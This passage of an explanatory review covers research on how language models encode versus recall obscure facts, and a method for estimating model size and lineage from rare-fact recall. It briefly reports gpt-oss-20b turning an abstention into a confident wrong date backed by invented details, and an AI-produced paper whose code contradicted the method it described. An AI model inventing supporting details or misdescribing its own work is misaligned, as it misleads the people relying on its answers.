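To try to prevent this, Calderon and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject obvious values when choosing which ones to hide. "South Africa", for example, is a poor choice if the passage has just mentioned Johannesburg. Further checks removed nearly two-thirds of the candidates. But a language model made these judgments, and a value that looks hard to guess may be easy for a stronger model that knows more about the subject.

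As a rough check on guessing, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, completed or answered only 14% of the passages correctly, so most values can't be obvious from the wording alone. Larger models may be much better at guessing, though, so 14% is not an upper limit on how often they guess correctly.

The researchers also found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. This difference suggests that the passage test detects stored facts. However, a value that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to reach by thinking, which would explain part of the difference.

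A cleaner control would give the model similar passages written after its training ended. The model can't have encoded the facts in them, so its rate of correct completions would measure how often it guesses right.

Experiments with planted text largely avoid the problem. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text after inserting biographies of invented people up to 256 times each. The biographies included details such as a birthday, a university and a random identification code. With 16 copies, a model with 8 billion parameters supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but with much lower accuracy when given only the person's name. Some details may have helped it guess others, but the gap between encoding and recall clearly also occurs outside Wikipedia.

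### Does the result extend to dedications?

The long-tail studies favored the older explanation for errors on rare facts, which is that models never learned those facts. Calderon and colleagues argue that today's leading models have learned most of these facts but can't recall them. Each explanation may be right about the models it was based on, since Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards, failed to encode more than half of the facts in *WikiProfile*.

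In *WikiProfile*, a "rare" fact comes from a Wikipedia page that few people viewed. Both the subjects and the source are less obscure than a dedication. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training text, and other websites copy its articles, so even a rarely viewed opening paragraph may be in the training text several times. Wikipedia seldom records dedications or acknowledgments. Calderon and colleagues accept that their findings may not hold outside Wikipedia, and the 94.5% figure for rare facts should not be applied to dedications.

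*Hubble* gives some reasons to expect much less encoding. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained a model on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, it memorized the inserted texts less well from the same number of copies. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end. But they also found that passages from unpopular books were memorized almost as well as passages from popular ones when the number of copies was the same. A model may therefore still recall an unpopular novel's dedication if enough pages quote it.

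The best guess is that models have encoded many of the dedications that people quote online, but few of those printed only in the book. Researchers could test this on an open model such as OLMo 3, whose training text they can search. They could choose dedications that appear there once, five times and 20 times, then compare how often the model completes each dedication with how often it answers an ordinary question about it. If the model had not learned the rare dedications, it would complete them no more often than dedications from books published after its training. If it had learned them but could not recall them when asked, it would complete them much more often than those later dedications but still fail the ordinary questions.

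Planting invented dedications in the training text, as in *Hubble*, would be even better because the researchers could control the number of copies and the wording, and could make the names impossible to guess. But this would require training a model from scratch, and the result might not apply to much larger commercial models.

Many other obscure claims are harder to check than a dedication. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of the claims, 68.4% were true, but another 30.5% could be neither confirmed nor refuted using Wikipedia and selected web pages. Those claims might be rare facts or inventions.

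### Right answers that never come out

Some knowledge may not appear in any answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared three small open models' answers with their internal activity on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each one, the researchers collected 1,000 sampled answers and measured how well different methods ranked right answers above wrong ones:

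$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

Some methods used only the models' outputs, such as the probability of each answer. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The probe's average $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, though the gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3.

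For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a 76% probability. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although that exact answer never appeared among the 1,000 samples.

On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. When the researchers added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above all the wrong ones on 9% of the questions. So even a thousand wrong answers to the same question don't prove that the model lacks the right one.

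It is less clear that the models knew the specific facts. Cheang and colleagues found that internal activity is a poor guide to whether an answer associated with the subject is true. A probe might favor the name of an author's sister because the model associates the two people, even if it has learned nothing about the dedication. A good control would be to add a false answer as closely associated with the subject as the true one and see whether the probe rejects it. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so it doesn't work for most commercial products.

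### What thinking adds

Thinking is easier to test because many models let users switch it on and off. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, sampled up to 100 answers to each question from three models, with thinking on and with it off. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA Verified. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the models were probably not just breaking hard questions into easier parts.

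Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking and 27.9% with normal thinking. This suggests that most of the gain on a single try came from the extra computation. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, and over many tries it never did as well as real reasoning.

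The content of the reasoning also helps by bringing up related facts. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave it the facts from its own reasoning, leaving out any statement that revealed the answer, and it was right again. Meaningless text of the same length did not help.

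The recalled facts can be false, however. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the final answers were correct when every fact the researchers could extract from the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions explain much of this difference, since they lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same question. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and found a slope of 0.84, where 1 would mean no effect. The true effect may be smaller, because some accuracy rates were based on as few as ten responses, and the random variation in such rates tends to flatten the slope.

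Longer thinking can also turn abstentions into errors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models at different thinking lengths. Most gained little accuracy from thinking longer, and several made more errors. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer after thinking less. One of its responses went from "maybe in 2005" to fair confidence in that year, which was wrong, and supported the date with invented details.

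These results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues, because switching thinking on can help a model recall a fact, while making it think for longer often adds little. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of computation can give a model information it lacks about an arbitrary fact. But even with thinking on, a model may not recall everything it could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve this reasoning.

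### Following up a wrong answer

Four follow-up tests can narrow down why a model named the wrong dedicatee. Each needs a new conversation, because a model may repeat a name it has already given.

The first test is a passage completion with thinking off. If the book is dedicated "For Anna Reed", the prompt contains the front matter up to "For". Chat models don't always continue a text as printed, so it's also worth trying the same passage followed by a direct question. If a blog post quotes the dedication, the researcher should try a passage from the post too, since the model may have learned the name there without seeing the book.

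The second is a multiple-choice question. The wrong options should be other people close to the author, or the spouse will be too easy to pick. If the question is asked eight times, with its four options in a new order each time, a model choosing at random has about a 3% chance of getting at least five right. A model that always picks the same name has a 25% chance of picking the right one, so success on one book is weak evidence that it knows the answer.

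The third test reverses the question by asking which of the author's novels is dedicated to Anna Reed. It works only if the author dedicated just one novel to her. The fourth test repeats the original question with thinking turned on. The researcher should record new errors as well as new correct answers, especially for books where the model previously abstained.

| Result after a wrong answer | Most likely explanation |
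|---|---|
| Completes the passage and is right with thinking | The model encoded the fact but needs extra computation to recall it |
| Completes the passage but is still wrong with thinking | The model encoded the fact but can't recall it from the question |
| Fails the passage but gets the reverse question right | The model may have learned the fact from another text, in the other order |
| Fails the passage but is right with thinking | The model guessed or inferred the answer, or learned it from another text |
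| Is right only on the multiple-choice question | The model has a weak memory of the fact or ruled out the other names |
| Fails every test | The model probably never encoded the fact, though another prompt might still bring it out |

These explanations are more reliable for a group of books than for one, because guesses can then be subtracted. Let $r$ be the share of passages the model completes correctly and $b$ the share it completes for similar books published after its training ended. The comparison should include only books whose dedicatee the model also got wrong at first. If it guesses equally well in both groups, the share it has encoded is

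$$e = \frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

Suppose a model gets 100 dedications wrong, then completes 30 of the passages correctly. It also correctly completes 12 of 100 passages from the newer books. The estimated share of the 100 dedications that the model has encoded is $(0.30 - 0.12)/0.88$, or about 20%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. About ten of its 30 correct completions were therefore probably guesses.

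## What rare-fact recall shows about a model's size and lineage

A fact that a model can't infer has to be stored in its parameters, so a model that recalls more obscure facts is probably larger. Developers rarely disclose the size of commercial models, so Li used recall of obscure facts to estimate it. The method separates small models from large ones quite well, but its estimates for the largest commercial models depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Li also compared models' wrong answers, because two models that make the same unlikely mistakes may have a common origin.

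### From recalled facts to parameters

If a model stores $F$ facts that take $b$ bits each, and each parameter holds at most $c$ bits, the number of parameters $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{F\,b}{c}.$$

The bound is valid but very low. At 9 bits per answer and 2 bits per parameter, all the answers to Li's 1,400 questions would fit in about 6,300 parameters, while the smallest model in the study has 135 million. To get a useful bound, we would need to know how many other equally obscure facts the model stores, and nobody has counted them.

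Li compares each commercial model with open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and estimates its size as that of an open model that would be expected to get the same score. Li describes recall as a lower bound on size, but these estimates can also be too high. For example, Li's method estimates 1.5 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion.

### Building the seven tiers

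The test has 200 questions in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Li first had GPT-5 write questions at specified levels of difficulty, but about 82% of them fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever level Li requested. Li attributes this to the limits of the model's own knowledge, but GPT-5 scored 80% on the fifth tier, so it evidently knows many obscure facts that it doesn't produce when asked for them.

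The harder questions come from records instead. Wikidata supplied 557, many about the founding years of universities, museums, bridges and towns. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or coauthor connected with their work. A model gets full credit if both parts are right and usually half if it names only the field. Li removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule and many that had ambiguous names.

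Six reference models then determined the tiers. They range from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google hasn't disclosed. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that all six got wrong.

### How the selection shapes the trend

Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, on the grounds that such questions tend to be ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Some surely were ambiguous, but a small model can also recall a fact that a larger one doesn't, perhaps because its developer trained it on a page that the other developer left out. The filter also removes these cases, which are evidence against a close link between size and recall.

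Suppose a weak model answers 450 of 1,000 questions correctly and a strong one 550, with 300 that both get right. The filter removes the 150 that only the weak model got right. On the remaining 850, the strong model scores 65% and the weak one 35%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 29.

The tiers affect the reference models' scores even more. Each model must answer every question in its own tier and the easier tiers, and none in the harder tiers. With seven equal tiers, this fixes the scores at one seventh, two sevenths and so on, however large the models are.

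| Reference model | Parameters | Score implied by the design | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 86% | 86% |

The five known sizes are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the implied scores already lie close to a straight line that rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. The line Li later fitted to all the open models rises by 15.9 points. Li attributes the straight line to how facts are distributed on the web, but the design would produce much the same line for the reference models even if that explanation were wrong.

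Li checked for this problem by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the line, which hardly changed the fit. But a reference model left out of the fit had still been used to help choose the questions. A better check would be to put the dropped questions back and compare the results.

The design can't fully explain the pattern, because it doesn't force the other open models to follow the line. SimpleQA's questions weren't chosen using a ladder of model sizes, but size still accounted for 90% of the variation across ten open models with published scores. So larger models probably do recall more rare facts, but the slope and straightness of Li's line depend heavily on the choice of reference models.

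### The fit and one size estimate

Li fitted the line to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With $A$ as the average score over the seven tiers and $N$ as the number of parameters in billions, the line is

$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.242.$$

It accounts for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.91$). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. A high $R^2$ is easier to get when the models vary this much in size, with the largest about 12,000 times the size of the smallest.

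OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Solving the equation for its size gives

$$\log_{10} N = \frac{0.826 - 0.242}{0.159} \approx 3.67,$$

so $N$ is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, from about 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion.

Most of that width arises because models of the same size recall different amounts. Chance in the choice of questions accounts for little of it, adding an error of about 1.5 points to GPT-5.5's score, which changes the estimate by roughly 25%.

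Even this interval is probably too narrow for the largest models. Li had only two sizes of open model with a trillion parameters or more to fit the top of the line, and the sixth tier depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. The design gives that model a score of about 86% whatever its real size, and the equation converts this score to roughly 7.3 trillion parameters. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main estimates, but this doesn't fix the problem, because the sixth tier still affects every other leading model's score.

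### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Such a model has two sizes: the total number of parameters and the smaller number active for each token.

Across 41 of these models, Li found that total parameter count predicted recall better than active parameter count, with $R^2$ values of 0.67 and 0.41. Part of the difference may arise because active counts vary less, which by itself lowers $R^2$.

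Individual models show the same pattern. A version of Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, scored 45%. That is close to the 47% scored by Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters for every token, and well above the 32% scored by Llama 3.2 3B. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those inactive for a given token.

### Do newer models store facts more efficiently?

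On many tests, small new models match much larger, older ones. Li cites a 2025 estimate by Huang and colleagues that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If this rate held for rare facts, models of a fixed size would gain about 1.3 points a month on Li's test.

Li looked for this gain in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After allowing for size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The data clearly rule out the predicted 1.3 points a month but are consistent with no gain.

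SimpleQA scores also barely changed over time at a given size, rising by 0.03 points a month, though this estimate is based on only ten models. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test that rewards reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Li argues that developers can make reasoning more compact because one method solves many problems, while each arbitrary fact has to be stored separately.

The argument is plausible, but Li's claim that "factual capacity does not compress" is stronger than the evidence supports. The top of the confidence interval is about 4 points a year, which on this scale is as much as a model would gain from nearly doubling in size every year. The list also includes some models twice, with thinking on and off, so the real interval is probably a little wider.

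Information theory sets a minimum number of bits for a fact, but models may store facts much less efficiently than that. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, marking the useful text let models store much more of it. Better preparation of training text could therefore improve recall at a fixed model size. Li's results suggest that developers of open models haven't gained much this way so far.

### How the estimates changed

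The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had around 9 trillion parameters. Its scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. Two outside readers found that the code had replaced these negative scores with zero, although the paper said they were left unchanged. The replacement raised small models' scores the most, which flattened the line relating score to model size and increased the size estimates for large models.

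In a public reply, Li said that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. Li also listed the estimates that other scoring choices produce and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper dropped the penalty, corrected or removed many questions, and gave intervals. The table combines figures from the reply and the revision.

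| Version and scoring | $R^2$ | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: penalty, negative tiers set to zero | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 40.8 trillion |
| First version: penalty, negative tiers kept | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 6.4 trillion |
| First version: no penalty | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 15.1 trillion |
| First version: no penalty, only mixtures of experts | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion | 22.1 trillion |
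| Revision: no penalty | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion | 7.3 trillion |
| Revision: penalty, negative tiers set to zero | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion | 18.0 trillion |
| Revision: penalty, negative tiers kept | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion | 4.8 trillion |

With no penalty, $R^2$ is almost the same in both versions, but the estimate of GPT-5.5's size fell from 7.6 trillion to 4.7 trillion parameters. A good fit to open models therefore does little to confirm the estimates for larger closed ones. Li accepted in a reply that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revision is more careful, but it still has no closed model of known size to check against.

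Some errors also survived the revision. The revised text names Nemotron-70B as the worst overestimate, at about 490 billion parameters, but the full results table gives 86 billion, and the equation agrees with the table. The most useful next step would be to repeat the whole exercise with new questions, which no one seems to have done.

### Refusals, training text and recall

If wrong answers carry no penalty, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so cautious models look smaller than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. From those scores, the equation gives about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. It is very unlikely that Anthropic made the newer model 22 times smaller. The newer model was more cautious, declining 85% of the fifth-tier questions, against 15% for the older one.

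Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Penalizing wrong answers instead would only change which models benefit. With a 2-point penalty, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often abstains, rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which nearly always guesses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

Changing the prompt would be a more direct fix, because a test of capacity should ask for a best guess. In the questions about researchers, Li invites the model to admit that it doesn't know the person but gives no credit for doing so. When Kalai and colleagues asked for a best guess on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by almost 6 points. A gain of that size on Li's test would more than double the estimate.

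Guessing can also inflate scores. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 20% and SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters, scored 18%. The small model can't know nearly as many obscure facts as GPT-5.5. Half the questions in that tier are about researchers, so half credit for guessing a common field may explain much of the small model's score. Li accepts that the tier is not a clean measure of knowledge.

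Differences in training text are harder to correct for. Using the line means assuming that models have had similar exposure to the facts, but a developer could raise a model's score without adding parameters by training it on more text about obscure subjects. Li's results show how much the amount of text about each fact matters. For 39 well-known subjects, models recalled names 73% of the time but founding or opening years only 47%. For 126 obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models also did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns. Li suggests that bibliographies constantly repeat details of journals, while a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of one article.

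Models also recall less than they store, as Calderon and colleagues found. This matters for size estimates because the share recalled varies between models. If it were constant, the open models used to fit the line would have the same shortfall. In 30 comparisons, turning thinking on changed the score by between −11.0 and +17.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Li's line gives an estimate of 181 billion without thinking and 2.2 trillion with it. Abstentions probably explain much of that difference, since without thinking the model scored only 34% on the fifth tier but gave wrong answers to just 2% of the questions.

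### Shared wrong answers

Two unrelated models can both give the correct year a museum opened because both were trained on the same encyclopedia. They are much less likely to give the same wrong year, so a shared error is stronger evidence that two models are related than a shared correct answer.

Li compared models on the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers, counting only those that both models answered wrongly, with abstentions left out. The measure is

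$$H = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions both models answered wrongly}}.$$

For pairs of models from different companies with at least ten such questions, the median was zero and the average was 2%. Li treats 30% or more as a sign that two models have the same underlying parameters, 10% to 30% as a sign of common ancestry, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training. The table shows some pairs.

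| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 89% | Update, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 41 | 56% | Same family, details undisclosed |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 22 | 0% | Same family, details undisclosed |
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 21 | 38% | Rival companies |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 11% | Disclosed parent |
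| Nemotron 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 8% | Disclosed parent |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B | 164 | 4% | Disclosed parent, according to Li |
| Nemotron Super 49B and Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 3% | Disclosed parent |

The last four rows are the best test of the method, and three of them fall below 10%. The rule would class the models in those three pairs as separately trained, even though the paper lists them as parent and child. Li's explanation is that heavy post-training changes how a model words its wrong answers. That could apply to questions about researchers but not to questions about years, because a wrong year can't be reworded. Post-training may also change which guess a model makes.

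Li therefore recommends looking at shared correct answers too. Of the questions that Nemotron 70B or Llama 3.1 70B got right, 81% were answered correctly by both. Such overlap is weaker evidence on its own, because good models know many of the same facts.

A low rate of shared errors is thus poor evidence that a company trained a new model from scratch. The sample for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is also small. With no matches in 22 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. Li calls such judgments suggestive and notes that outsiders can't verify them for closed models.

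High rates also have innocent explanations. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, and more than 100 pairs reached 20%. Llama 3.1 70B is in many of those pairs, perhaps because other developers trained on text it had generated. Two models may also have learned the same mistake from one web page.

Faulty answer keys can also create false matches. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017. Any two models that answered 2017 would have appeared to share an error until Li corrected the key.

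Li ran each model only once, so it is unclear how close 56% is to the rate two identical models would reach. A researcher could estimate that rate by asking one model the same questions twice and counting how often it repeats its own wrong answers.

The same comparison could work with book dedications, provided the researcher leaves out obvious guesses such as the author's spouse. If two models are asked who different authors dedicated their books to and repeatedly invent the same unusual names, they probably share an origin or some training text.
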